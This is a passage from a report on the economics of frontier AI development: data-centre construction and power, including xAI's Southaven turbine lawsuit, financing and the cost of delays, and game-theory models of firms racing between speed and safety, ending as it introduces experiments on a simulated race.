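Meta also houses chips in tents with aluminium frames and a weatherproof fabric skin, which it calls "rapid deployment structures", according to Data Center Frontier's *Meta’s Dual-Track Data Center Strategy*. At Prometheus it began clearing ground for one group of five in June 2025 and had roofs on all of them by mid-January. Based on the time Epoch AI usually allows between roofing and operation, they should have been running by mid-June. But the gas plant that was to supply them wasn't ready, and Epoch AI's *Meta Prometheus* puts their start at about the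 end of November, a delay that uses up most of the construction time the tents saved.

So the most valuable shortcut is to generate electricity on site. Measured AI's *xAI's Colossus Cluster* contrasts Amazon's New Carlisle and Microsoft's Fairwater, which rely on the grid, with xAI, which built its own gas plant and ran two of its three Memphis data centres from it. Generating its own power is a large part of how xAI opened Colossus 2 in eight months, and it is also why the company is in court.

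### The gas turbines at Southaven

Colossus 2 is in Memphis, Tennessee, but its power plant is just over the state line in Southaven, Mississippi. Gaffney's *The data center backlash comes for SpaceXAI's Colossus* explains that the grid couldn't deliver enough electricity on the company's timetable, so xAI brought in gas turbines on trailers. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* suggests that xAI may have chosen Mississippi to get approval faster.

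It had already faced one dispute in Tennessee. *Primary documents*, an unsigned wiki about the case, records that the Memphis health department permitted 15 turbines there in July 2025. The NAACP, a civil rights organisation, appealed, and the local air pollution board dismissed the appeal six to one.

In the same month, Mississippi's environmental regulator told xAI that it wouldn't need air permits for the turbines at Southaven, reasoning that they were mobile, because each sat on a trailer, and temporary, because each would stay for less than 12 months. The first arrived in August. There were 27 by December, 57 by June 2026 and 69 by July, more than double the number the company had previously acknowledged. By then the plant could generate about 1,775 megawatts, enough for more than 1.4 million homes. Nearby residents describe a constant drone that a $7 million sound wall does little to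 muffle.

The NAACP sued in April 2026. It says the first 27 turbines could emit about 1,700 tons a year of nitrogen oxides, a main cause of smog, and it wants a court to order pollution controls and fines. Its lawyers at Earthjustice and the Southern Environmental Law Center base the case on the rule that an owner must get a permit before building a new stationary source of pollution. They argue that the exemption for portable engines covers much smaller machines. According to Greenberg Traurig's *DOJ Motion Raises Questions About Clean Air Act Citizen Suits*, each of these turbines weighs more than 200,000 pounds and is about as long as two lorry trailers end to end. Federal law also defines a stationary turbine as one that doesn't propel itself while it works, even if it is mounted on a vehicle, so putting the turbines on trailers looks like a weak defence.

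xAI replies that it relied on what the regulator told it, and that the NAACP has no standing to sue. It has powerful support. In June the US Justice Department asked the court to let it join the case and dismiss it, on the grounds that cutting off Colossus 2 would threaten AI innovation and national security. A Pentagon official swore that xAI's model, Grok, was one of only four proprietary frontier models able to support national-security work. Mississippi's governor, Tate Reeves, wrote to the court too, according to Route Fifty's *Department of Justice sides with Elon Musk’s xAI in Southaven lawsuit* (2026). In a brief to the appeals court in October, the company said that the American military relies on Grok for targeting in a continuing conflict, as Bot Mutiny's *xAI Tells Court Military Uses Grok for Targeting* (2026) reports.

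The court has sided with the NAACP on the main preliminary questions. On October 19 Judge Debra Brown ruled that the government could join the case but not end it. The ruling left open whether xAI had broken the law (The Dispute Index, *DOJ's xAI dismissal power rejected in NAACP pollution suit*, 2026). The Justice Department has also filed a claim against the NAACP, seeking a declaration that it can end the case (Moltzen, *Trump administration sues NAACP to kill pollution case against xAI*, 2026).

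On October 30 Brown denied xAI's own request to dismiss the suit. *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines* (Stan, 2026) reports the judge's ruling that the turbines are not exempt as mobile sources. The judge also ruled that the regulator's opinion doesn't bind the court, although the regulator had "fairly notified" xAI of its position. The case now goes ahead, and the court has yet to decide on penalties.

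Meanwhile, the company agreed with the regulator in July to remove all 69 turbines by 2027 (Nguyen, 2026, *SpaceXAI to remove 69 temporary turbines at Southaven facility by 2027*). By the end of August it had shut down 11 (Bennett, 2026, *SpaceXAI says 11 turbines shut down at Southaven facility*). By then, the oldest had been there for the full 12 months. The company says permanent power will replace the turbines.

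The regulator had told xAI in writing that it could go ahead, so xAI did not simply ignore it. But the regulator gave its view on an exemption before the first turbine arrived, and the number of turbines then grew to 69. A federal court did not rule on the exemption until October 2026, when Colossus 2 had been running for a year.

The possible fines wouldn't have deterred a company in a hurry. They can reach $124,426 a day for each violation, or about $3.4 million a day if each of the 27 turbines in the complaint counts as one violation. Cleanview, an energy-data firm that Gaffney cites, estimates that AI data centres can bring in $10 million to $12 million a year per megawatt. At that rate, the turbines' 495 megawatts could support revenue of roughly $14 million to $16 million a day. A court may count violations differently, and revenue isn't profit, but only an order to switch off the turbines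 would cost the company more than waiting for a permit would have.

### Where the money comes from

As their free cash flow has shrunk, the big companies have borrowed more to pay for data centres. They have to repay bonds with interest on fixed dates, however AI is doing. Selling shares avoids these payments, and SpaceX raised $75 billion this way in June, but the buyers expect growth.

A company that rents a data centre doesn't have to pay the purchase price, and the obligation usually doesn't appear as debt on its balance sheet until the lease begins. Microsoft has $329.1 billion in leases that have not yet begun, nearly twice its planned capital expenditure for 2026.

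Meta has put its Hyperion campus into a separate company. According to TensorFeed, an online tracker of AI infrastructure, the campus was a $10 billion Meta project until it became a $27 billion joint venture in October 2025. Blue Owl Capital, an investment firm, holds 80% and Meta 20%. Outside investors supply most of the money, the venture builds the campus and Meta rents it. When Meta announced the deal, it disclosed that its leases would run for four years at first, with options to extend. It also agreed to pay the venture, up to a limit, if it left during the first 16 years and the campus had lost too much of its value. The $27 billion is only part of the total cost, which Epoch AI expects to be $78.2 billion for the finished site and its chips.

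Some suppliers also invest in their own customers, as in the deals that tie Nvidia, Google and Amazon to Anthropic and OpenAI. Suppose a chip maker buys $10 billion of shares in an AI developer, and the developer spends the money on the chip maker's chips. The chip maker gets the $10 billion back as sales. If the chips cost $4 billion to make, it has in effect paid $4 billion for shares priced at $10 billion. The developer gets chips it couldn't otherwise have afforded.

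It is not improper for a chip maker to invest in a developer that buys its chips, and suppliers in many industries lend to their customers. A chip maker may also be better placed than a bank to judge whether a developer will succeed. But the sales then depend partly on the chip maker's own money, so they are weaker evidence that anyone else wants the product. If the developer fails, the chip maker loses both its investment and a customer.

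According to *Elon Is Doing It Again* (Knuhtsen, Eliahou Ontiveros and Patel, 2026), SpaceX now aims to build about 13 gigawatts of capacity in 2027. The paper describes this as possible and reports that 3.6 gigawatts are already under construction. At Epoch AI's rate of $38 million a megawatt, the 13 gigawatts would cost between $350 billion and $490 billion, depending on whether that figure includes cooling. The share sale in June would cover at most about a fifth of the cost. The rest would have to come from lenders, suppliers and customers, most of whom will want the machines working on time.

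### What a delay costs

If a site cost $40 billion, close to the estimate for New Carlisle, and its owner wrote the cost off evenly over five years, it would lose $8 billion of its value a year, or about $22 million a day. If the site stood idle for six weeks, the shortest delay that Anthropic has announced for training its next model, it would lose $0.92 billion of its value while producing nothing.

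Five years is a short life to assume for the whole site. If 65% of the money instead went on equipment with a life of six years, as at Alphabet, and the rest on buildings that last 20, the cost would fall to about $14 million a day, or $0.58 billion over six weeks. If the owner had borrowed all $40 billion at 5%, interest would add $5.5 million a day. Switching the machines off would save little, because electricity for a site drawing 1,200 megawatts costs about $1.4 million a day at $50 a megawatt-hour.

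The $0.92 billion measures how much of the chips' short working life the company wastes during the delay. It isn't an extra expense, because accountants write the site down whether or not anybody uses it. Lost revenue is an alternative measure, and on Cleanview's figures a site the size of New Carlisle would forgo $1.2 billion to $1.4 billion in six weeks. Adding the two together would be double counting, since the revenue pays for the chips.

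When a company rents computing capacity, its contract sets the cost. Anthropic's fixed commitments to Google and Amazon total at least $231.3 billion. Spread evenly from the company's stock-market listing to the end of each contract, they come to roughly $80 million a day. Actual payments may vary, but a developer with commitments this large can't save much by leaving machines idle.

A company that delays also falls behind its competitors. If the record for the largest site's capacity continues to double every seven months, it rises by about 15% in six weeks.

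### Why the machines needn't stop

A company can postpone a training run without leaving its chips idle. Epoch AI notes that a data centre can run many jobs at once or divide its chips among several users. SpaceX, Anthropic and Cursor, a maker of coding software, already share Colossus 2. Google and Microsoft say they are short of capacity, so a company could probably find other uses for its chips quickly. It could run existing models on them for paying customers or lend them to its safety researchers.

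Suppose that customers pay for three quarters of the $40 billion site during the six weeks, and safety researchers use the rest. The researchers' share of the write-off is $230 million. That is expensive for six weeks of research, but it is a quarter of the cost of leaving the whole site idle, and the company gets something for it. It is unclear whether safety teams could make good use of a quarter of a gigawatt at short notice, because they would need experiments ready to run and enough people to study the results.

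Using training computers to serve customers instead would waste some of the equipment, because training needs a faster and more expensive network than most customers do. Customers may also pay less for an older model if a rival has just released a better one. These losses are probably modest for a delay of a few weeks but could be serious over a year, because a developer that has signed ten-year contracts is counting on revenue from models it hasn't trained yet.

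Delaying construction is much harder to make up for. A half-built data hall can't be used, and the landlord, the utility and the lender have all planned around the opening date. If one company holds back, a competitor may also take the capacity. OpenAI dropped a plan to expand at Abilene, and Microsoft took the neighbouring 900-megawatt site, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate*.

This weakens the common argument that a company can't afford to pause because billions of dollars' worth of chips would sit idle. A short training delay wouldn't impose that cost. The stronger objection is that rivals would use the time to get ahead, regardless of who paid for the chips.

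### If the money runs out

Companies signed all of these contracts on the assumption that revenue would keep growing. If that growth stopped, or investors decided it was about to, companies would first cancel the sites they hadn't started building, and the size of the largest data centre would no longer double every seven months.

Safety work would be at risk because it is one of the costs that managers can cut quickly. A developer with revenue of $100 billion a year might owe $60 billion of it to lenders, landlords and cloud suppliers, leaving $40 billion for everything else, including salaries, research and safety. If revenue fell by a fifth, the developer would still owe $60 billion and would have only $20 billion left. Managers would probably favour whatever brings in money soonest. That would include some safety work, since businesses won't buy a model that leaks their data, but research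 into dangers that may appear in three years' time would be harder to justify.

A bust could also leave fewer competitors. Alphabet, Amazon and Microsoft have other large businesses to support them, and they could buy chips cheaply from developers that failed. In the simple contest model, total spending falls when firms drop out. Two rich survivors might find it easier to agree on a slower pace, but they would also be harder for anyone outside to challenge.

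If investment in AI crashed, the machines would remain. After the telecoms crash of 2001, other companies used the optical cables that bankrupt firms had laid, and paid far less than the cables had cost. Chips age much faster than cables, so a glut of computing power might last only a few years. During that time, cheap training would help university safety researchers, but also new companies with no safety team.

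The most dangerous period might come just before a company fails. A developer about to run out of cash has a strong reason to release a model early, because the company will survive if the model sells. If the model causes harm, the developer loses little, since it was going to fail anyway, and other people bear most of the loss.

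## Economic models of the choice between speed and safety

In the contest models described earlier, the most a company can lose is its money. Newer models add a disaster that hurts all the companies and becomes more likely as they go faster. Most describe the danger with a hazard rate, the chance per unit of time that a disaster happens, given that it has not happened yet. A hazard rate of 1% a month means about an 11% chance of disaster over a year.

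The economists and philosophers who build these models assume that the danger exists. They work out how much risk rival companies would choose to take, and whether the companies themselves would be better off taking less.

### Cutting safety to win

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, which is a random number between zero and a maximum, µ, and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 for no precautions and 1 for complete safety. The team with the highest score, c − s, builds its AI first. That AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster, so only the winner's safety level affects the risk. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, the chance of disaster is 30%.

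A working AI is worth 1 to the team that built it, and a disaster leaves everyone with 0. A team whose rival succeeds gets 1 − e, where e measures the enmity between teams. If e is 0, a team doesn't mind who wins, and if e is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The parameter µ sets how much skill counts, and when it is large, a team gains little by skimping on safety.

Suppose no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. Each of n teams then has a 1/n chance of winning. If one of them lowers its safety level, s, by a small amount, ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning is worth s × e more than watching a rival succeed, so the team gains εse/µ from the cut. It loses ε/n, because it runs the extra risk only if it wins. The gain and the loss are equal when s = µ/(en), and every team chooses that level, or complete safety if the formula gives more than 1. Adding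 teams lowers the safety level because each team is less likely to win, and so less likely to face the risk it took.

If every team knows every team's capability, the most capable team always wins, but the runner-up's capability limits how careful the winner can be. A runner-up that trails by Δ can overtake the leader only by choosing a safety level Δ lower. The leader picks the highest safety level at which overtaking isn't worthwhile for the runner-up, which is Δ/e, where e is the enmity between teams. With a gap of 0.3 and full enmity (e = 1), the leader's safety level is only 0.3.

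A third possibility is that each team knows only its own capability. Weak teams then take large risks to make up for their weakness, and strong teams take smaller ones. Armstrong and colleagues derive a formula for the chance of disaster in each case. With µ set at 2, the formulas give:

| Chance of disaster | Teams know nothing | Teams know their own capability | Teams know every capability |
|---|---|---|---|
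| 2 teams, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 teams, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 teams, e = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

Two bitter rivals take no risk when they know nothing about either team's capability, but they cause a disaster 42% of the time when they know each other's. Adding teams raises the risk throughout this table. However, extra teams can lower the risk if skill matters much more and teams know only their own capability, because only weak teams cut corners and the winner of a large field is seldom weak.

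The teams in this model choose once and can't react to each other. They also share little fear of disaster. At full enmity, a disaster leaves a losing team no worse off, because its payoff from losing is already zero.

### When a race stops

*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two competing firms that react to each other. Both advance their technology at the same steady speed until they choose to stop, and a firm that stops can't restart. A firm's profit rises with its own technology and falls with its rival's. The hazard rate of a disaster depends on the technology of whichever firm is ahead, and a disaster permanently ends both firms' profits. Only development creates this risk, so it disappears once both firms have stopped, and they keep earning from what they have built.

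A firm that continues for another moment raises all its future profits by some percentage, but also runs a small risk of losing them all. It should therefore continue as long as the percentage gain per month is larger than the risk of loss per month.

Suppose the two firms share a fixed prize. A firm that has been developing for t months, against a rival that has been developing for u months, gets the share e^(at)/(e^(at) + e^(au)). If it continues developing, its share grows at a proportional rate of a times the rival's share, since it can only win what the rival still holds. The hazard rate is bt. Let a be 0.2 and b be 0.005, so that the hazard rate starts at zero and rises by half a percentage point every month.

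When the firms are level, each holds half the prize, and the gain from continuing is a/2, or 10% a month. The hazard rate reaches 10% after 20 months, and neither firm continues past that point. A firm that stops there knows its rival will see it stop, and the rival then stops too because it would gain too little from continuing alone.

The lower limit is when a firm would stop if its rival never started. That firm already holds most of the prize, so it has less to gain from continuing, only a/(e^(at) + 1) a month. This gain falls to the hazard rate after about 7.4 months. Fudenberg and Koh prove that the leading firm stops between the two limits in every equilibrium, where neither firm could do better by changing its plan alone. The chance of a disaster by then is 13% if it stops at 7.4 months and 63% if it stops at 20 months.

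The outcome between those limits depends on how patient the firms are and which one stops first. If they care about the distant future almost as much as the present, then in one equilibrium one firm stops after about 11 months and the other after about 14. The firm that stops first gets only 35% of the prize but has a 61% chance of surviving. If both had continued until month 20, it would have had half the prize and a 37% chance of surviving, which is worth less.

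The prize never grows in this example, so the firms take all the risk only to divide a fixed amount. If they could make a binding agreement, they would stop at once. Suppose instead that the prize each firm competes for also grew by 2% with every month of its own development. Under a joint plan, the firms would then stop after four months, when the hazard rate reaches 2%, but the upper limit for rivals would rise to 24 months.

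This analysis assumes that the danger ends when development does. If a dangerous system stays dangerous while people use it, stopping development keeps the hazard from growing but doesn't remove it. A firm that already faces a high hazard has little future left to protect, so it has less reason to stop. With the original numbers and a discount rate of 0.25% a month, a firm five months into the race would gain by stopping, but a firm a year into it would gain by continuing.

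### Late news and distrust

A firm that stops may have to wait for its rival to notice, and until then the rival pulls ahead and the danger continues. Fudenberg and Koh model this by having the news arrive after a random delay. If the average delay is long enough, neither firm gains by stopping first, so racing until disaster becomes an equilibrium. If the average delay is short enough, it is no longer an equilibrium. Each firm would still rather stop second, so both may continue past the upper limit, but the time by which they can exceed it shrinks roughly in proportion to the average delay.

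In the paper's numerical example, the hazard rate is constant and a continuing race ends in disaster after one period on average. Even so, racing forever is an equilibrium only if news that one firm has stopped takes more than 15 periods on average to reach the other. Firms that stop together can expect the equivalent of ten periods of current profit, compared with about 1.2 if they race forever, so stopping is worthwhile even if there is only a small chance that the rival will notice in time.

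Distrust does more damage, as when each firm believes its rival may be the kind that never stops rather than a rational one. If the news takes two periods on average to arrive, every equilibrium ends in disaster when each firm sees less than about a 9% chance that its rival is rational. Between 9% and 17%, the firms may stop together or race forever, depending on what they expect of each other. Above 17%, a firm can benefit from stopping first. At 50%, the chance that two rational firms race forever is at most about 4%.

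These thresholds are so low because the example makes disaster imminent and a safe future very valuable. They shouldn't reassure anyone about real companies.

Faster news can also make a race more likely. Two firms that trust each other a little may both plan to stop on a set date, but if news travels quickly, each is tempted to keep going until it has confirmed that the other stopped. If each firm sees an 8% chance that the other is rational, and the average delay in news falls from three periods to one, firms that could have stopped together will always race. Stopping first becomes worthwhile only when the delay falls below about 0.6 periods.

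### How much of the speed comes from the prize

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, has companies choose how fast to go. Three AI developers each decide what share of their computing power to put into capability research. Safety research gets a fixed 5% and customers get the rest. The model covers a "takeoff" period that begins with AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and ends with AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Capability, F, rises from 0 to 1 over this period, and the hazard rate, λ, is

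λ = [h(F) + k(F) × dF/dt] × e^(−S)

The first term, h(F), is the danger of using a system of that capability, which adds up month by month. The second is the danger of training a stronger system whose properties nobody knows yet, and it grows with the speed of progress, dF/dt. S, the stock of safety knowledge, reduces both. At the assumed rate, a year of safety research cuts the hazard at every later stage to about 36% of what it would have been. Slowing down means living with each dangerous system for longer, but also knowing more about safety before building the next one.

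A developer that finishes sooner gets its payoff earlier and has a better chance of winning a commercial prize. A year's head start multiplies its odds against a rival by 2.5. Its speed also increases the danger for everyone, but when there are three developers, each considers only a third of the hazard it adds. Gan uses the term "hazard externality" for the effect of ignoring the rest. Nobody in this model considers losses to people outside the industry, even under a common rule.

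Gan compares racing with a common rule under which all three developers have the same research share, set to maximise their joint payoff. Under the rule, another month of delay is worthwhile if it lowers the accumulated hazard by 0.25 percentage points. A racing developer would need a reduction of 8.3 points to accept the same delay. Of that figure, 0.25 points reflect impatience, 0.5 the hazard externality and about 7.5 the contest for the prize.

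| | Computing power spent on capability research | Length of takeoff, months | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three racing developers | 50% | 18 | 75% |
| Each counts all the hazard it adds | 3.1% | 37 | 33% |
| The prize doesn't depend on speed | 0.33% | 55 | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 | 6% |

The 37 months follow from Gan's formula for arrival dates, and the other figures are Gan's own.

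The share of the extra risk that comes from the contest depends on which cause is removed first. Removing the contest first, by making the prize independent of speed, cuts the risk from 75% to 12%, which closes 91% of the gap between racing and the common rule. If each developer must first count all the hazard it adds, the risk falls to 33%, and removing the contest then closes the remaining 39% of the gap. Averaged over both orders, the contest accounts for 65% of the gap and the hazard externality for 35%. The order matters because the two causes multiply each other, so a developer that counts only a third of its hazard responds three times as strongly to any reason to hurry.

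If the risk at full speed is 25% instead of 75%, the contest's average share drops to 44%, and the hazard externality becomes the larger cause.

The inputs to these calculations are scenario assumptions, not estimates. Gan takes the 18 months, the 75% risk and the three companies from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also assumes that racing developers put half their computing power into research, then adjusts how strongly the contest rewards speed until the model produces that share. The contest looks important partly because Gan attributed to it whatever speed the other causes couldn't explain.

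The method fails if the risk at full speed is below about 12%. Impatience and the hazard externality alone would then push developers past the assumed speed, leaving none of that speed to attribute to the contest. Gan cites surveys of AI researchers with median risk estimates of 5% to 10%, but argues that the risk of a full-speed takeoff should be higher than these general estimates.

The 69-month figure also assumes that computing power doubles every six months whatever the developers do. By the end of the slow path, 0.06% of the total computing power would be more than three times what the racing developers used for research at the start. In practice, slower progress might reduce revenue and therefore the construction of new computing capacity. A milder common rule would achieve much less. If it could delay the end of the takeoff by at most 12 months, the risk would still be 47%.

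### More developers, open publication and one developer's restraint

In Gan's model, two developers put 11% of their computing power into research and run a 53% risk. With three developers, the risk is 75%. With four or five, they put in the maximum of 95%, and the risk is 81%. Each new developer gives the others another rival to take the prize from and reduces the share of the hazard that each one takes into account. These figures assume that the total hazard at a given speed doesn't depend on the number of developers. If each developer adds its own hazard instead, each may slow down as the number grows beyond three, but the total risk still rises in every case Gan calculated, up to five developers.

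*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion with a different model. In it, firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety, and splitting the industry into more firms shifts resources towards speed. Beyond a critical number of firms, they race even though they expect success to leave them worse off. In an article from UChicago Harris (2026), where two of the three researchers work, Dziuda explains that a disaster would hit a firm whether or not it joined the race, so it may as well try to win.

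The same critical number of firms determines whether extra resources make the outcome safer. Giving every firm more resources always makes AI arrive sooner, but in a market with few firms it can also improve safety, because they can do more safety work. A limit on computing power could therefore reduce the risk in a crowded market and increase it in a concentrated one.

Gan's most surprising result is that if every developer published its capability findings immediately, they would all slow to the pace of the common rule without being forced to. Nobody could get ahead, so the contest would disappear, and so would the hazard externality. With three developers, one developer's research would move the shared frontier a third as far as if all three made the same effort. It would also bring the payoff forward and add hazard by a third as much, so each developer would weigh speed against danger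 in the same proportions as the whole industry.

That result holds only if developers publish all their research immediately. A delay gives the developer a head start, and secret research brings back the incentive to race. Foreign competitors can also read whatever the developers publish. The disaster in Gan's model is a loss of control over AI, so the model excludes the risk that criminals would use the published methods.

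If only one developer slows down, the risk falls much less than under the common rule. If it cuts its research to the 0.06% set by the rule, its two rivals slow from 50% to 35%, and the risk falls from 75% to 57%, about 27% of the reduction that the rule would bring. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more hopeful, according to UChicago Harris, because in their model a firm that can convincingly commit to caution leads its competitors to slow down too. In Gan's model, rivals respond to a small cut by slowing down if the prize is worth more than three times what each developer gets simply by surviving, and by speeding up if it is worth less. Gan's main scenario sets the prize at exactly three times that amount, so a small cut has no effect on rivals.

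Requiring all three developers to spend 25% of their computing power on safety would lower the risk only to 54%, because they would put the other 75% into capability research. Gan therefore expects the White House accord of September 2026 to have little effect on speed, since it provides for safety audits but doesn't limit the pace.

### Does a greater danger slow the race?

In *Racing to Ruin*, a higher hazard rate makes firms stop earlier. Tan (2026) argues in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* that raising the severity of a potential disaster doesn't slow the race at all.

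Suppose that deploying an AI system has a 20% chance of causing a disaster that costs every firm an amount D. Otherwise, the firm that deploys it gets 100 and its rival gets nothing. A firm that deploys first can expect 80 − 0.2D. If it waits and its rival deploys, it can expect −0.2D. Deploying is better by 80 however large D is, because the firm bears the same expected disaster cost either way. If D is 1,000, the firm deploys even though it expects to lose 120, because it would expect to lose 200 if its rival deployed instead. Tan calls such cases the "suicide region".

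The size of a potential disaster can deter a firm only if the firm's own restraint makes the disaster less likely. In Tan's model, the rival deploys anyway, so restraint prevents nothing. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the rival sees the firm stop and soon stops too, which removes the danger.

Tan proposes making firms liable for unsafe deployment or having the winner share the prize. In the example above, a winner that had to give half the prize to its rival would gain nothing by being first. Liability is less reliable, because nobody can collect damages after a disaster that destroys everything. Tan expects it to work only as a deterrent.

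A second model by Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, allows for both kinds of rival. Firms can slow, pause and restart development. The danger arises only when the leader's capability is above a safety threshold, which rises at a steady rate as safety research advances. Firms can avoid the danger by pacing, or deliberately slowing capability gains so that safety research can keep up, without stopping development.

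If the hazard is low, firms race and can't sustain pacing. If it is high, pacing is an equilibrium, but racing at all times is not. Between these levels, either can happen, depending on what each firm expects the other to do. In one of the paper's examples, a firm with a small lead faces a rival that always races. The leader gets a payoff of 0.3448 by racing and 0.3396 by slowing until the rival catches up. The difference is only 1.5%, but it keeps the race going even though both firms would prefer pacing.

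This middle case may be the most relevant to policy, because a change in expectations alone could end the race. Both firms' expectations would have to change, since neither gains by slowing down while it expects the other to race.

### What companies can see about each other

More information raises the risk in Armstrong and colleagues' model but often lowers it in the later ones. The models differ in what companies can observe and whether they can respond to what they observe.

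In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, teams observe capability and then choose a safety level once. A leader that knows the runner-up is close cuts its safety level just enough to stay in front. Because each team chooses only once, none can slow down to see whether the others follow. In *Racing to Ruin*, by contrast, a firm can risk stopping because its rival will see it stop and respond.

Risk can also fall when firms can see a rival's capability and respond to it. In a version of *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, a firm's internal models stay hidden until it deploys them. The longer they stay hidden, the bigger the lead the firm can build before its rival notices and starts racing. At intermediate levels of hazard, pacing lasts only if this delay is short. Rules requiring disclosure of what developers have built internally would therefore reduce the risk in this model, but would increase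 it in Armstrong and colleagues' model.

Learning that it is behind may make a company hurry, but open publication in Gan's model gives the company the leader's findings, so it is no longer behind.

In *AI Safety and Competition*, Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) study two firms that can each release a product now or test it first. If their technologies are similar, a firm that waits learns from its rival's release whether its own product is safe. This gives both firms a reason to wait, and sometimes too few release. But the advantage of being first can make them release too early. As a product becomes more likely to be unsafe, the typical outcome changes from premature release to too little release. When the danger is great enough, neither firm would release even if they cooperated. Choi and colleagues note that the same reasoning applies to self-driving cars, which companies can fully test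 only on real roads.

### Which assumptions drive the results

| Result | Main assumptions behind it | If they don't hold |
|---|---|---|
| Knowing rivals' capabilities raises risk (Armstrong and colleagues) | Teams choose their safety level once, at the same time | Firms may use what they see to restrain each other |
| Rivals stop by a definite point (Fudenberg and Koh, *Racing to Ruin*) | Firms see each other stop and can't restart; the danger ends with development | They may race until disaster, or threaten to restart |
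| A high hazard favours pacing (Fudenberg and Koh, *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*) | Safety research advances at a fixed rate, even during a race | Slower safety research makes racing more likely |
| The contest causes most of the extra risk (Gan) | A 75% risk at full speed; developers put half their computing power into research | At a 25% risk, the hazard externality matters more |
| Open publication slows developers (Gan) | They publish everything at once, and foreign rivals don't matter | Delays and secret research bring back the race |
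| More firms mean more risk (Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues) | Firms split a fixed pool of resources between speed and safety | Each firm may slow down, though Gan still finds a higher total risk |
| A worse disaster doesn't deter (Tan) | The rival will deploy anyway | The size of the disaster matters again |

Several of these models also leave out customers who avoid unsafe products and regulators who can keep such products off the market. A disaster that ends every firm's profits is a poor description of a faulty robot or an insecure camera, which harms some people and may send business to competitors.

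The firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model also know the hazard rate and agree on it. In practice, nobody can measure the hazard rate of a frontier AI system, and company leaders disagree widely about it. In the example with the 20-month limit, suppose one firm believes the hazard rate is half its true value. If its rival stops at month 20, that firm will carry on alone for about four more months, and the chance of disaster will rise from 63% to 77%.

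## Experiments in which people and AI models play a development race

The economic models assume that companies choose their best reply to a rival. Two studies examined how people and language models choose in practice. In July 2026, Fernández Domingos and Han had pairs of strangers play a simple race for small sums of money (*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*). In August, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues gave the same game to seven language models (*Humans Are More Diverse*).

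### The rules

Each player runs a company. In every round, both players choose Safe or Unsafe development without knowing the other's choice. A Safe choice moves the company forward one step, and an Unsafe choice one and a half. The race lasts at least five rounds and has a 20% chance of ending after the fifth and each later round, so it lasts nine rounds on average. In nine rounds, a company that always chooses Safe covers 9 steps and one that always chooses Unsafe covers 13.5.

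The company in front at the end wins 100 points, and tied companies get 50 each. Companies also earn a little in every round. If both choose Safe, each gets 1 point, because safety work deducts a point from each. If both choose Unsafe, each gets 2. If their choices differ, the Unsafe company gets 2.4 and the Safe one gets 0.6.

A company that wins or ties for first place may suffer a setback that wipes out all its earnings from the race. The chance of this setback equals the share of rounds in which the company chose Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%. A company that loses never faces this risk, however often it chose Unsafe.

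| Expected points for each player | Maximum risk 10% | Maximum risk 60% | Maximum risk 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both always Safe | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| Both always Unsafe | 61.2 | 27.2 | 6.8 |
| Always Unsafe, against a Safe rival | 109.4 | 48.6 | 12.2 |
| Always Safe, against an Unsafe rival | 5.4 | 5.4 | 5.4 |

At the two higher risk levels, both players would gain from agreeing to be careful, but each would be tempted to cheat once. In a nine-round race against a rival who always chooses Safe, a single Unsafe choice gives a half-step lead, which wins the whole prize. With a maximum risk of 60%, that choice carries only a 6.7% chance of a setback and raises the player's expected score from 59 to 103 points.

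At 90% risk, the loser can do better than the winner. Suppose one player always chooses Unsafe and the other does so in every round except the first. The second player finishes half a step behind, avoids the risk and collects 16.6 points, while the winner can expect about 12.

### Where the design comes from

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019; journal version 2020) introduced the Safe and Unsafe choices in a mathematical model based on evolutionary game theory. Companies in the model tend to copy rivals that earn more, so successful strategies spread.

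In a short race, the final prize matters far more than income along the way. Suppose an Unsafe company moves s times as fast as a Safe one, and a company that is always Unsafe has probability p of suffering a setback. Two Unsafe companies finish s times sooner than two Safe ones, but each keeps its winnings with probability 1 − p. Both would therefore do better if both were Safe when (1 − p)s < 1, which is equivalent to p > 1 − 1/s.

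Safe development spreads only at a higher risk than that. A Safe company gets half the prize against another Safe company and nothing against an Unsafe one. An Unsafe company gets half the prize against another Unsafe company and all of it against a Safe one, so its total is three times as large. Safe development therefore spreads only if p > 1 − 1/(3s).

When s is 1.5, as in the experiments, the thresholds are 33% and 78%. Below 33%, the companies are better off taking the risk. Above 78%, they become Safe without regulation. Between the thresholds, they would all gain from being Safe, but Unsafe development spreads anyway. Han and colleagues recommend rules that require safety in this range. With five companies, the upper threshold rises to 94%, because a single Unsafe company can take the prize from all the Safe ones.

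A regulator who doesn't know how risky development is could easily make the wrong rule. In *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives*, Han, Pereira and colleagues (2021) model a race in which careful companies can slow down reckless rivals by giving up some of their own speed. This can reduce dangerous development, but it can also prevent companies from taking worthwhile risks. Rewarding careful companies avoids that problem in several of their scenarios.

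*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) proposes punishing only companies that pledge to be Safe and then break the pledge, so the regulator doesn't need to know the risk in advance. *Artificial intelligence development races in heterogeneous settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2022) found less Unsafe development when a few companies compete with many others and most compete with only a few.

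### How people played

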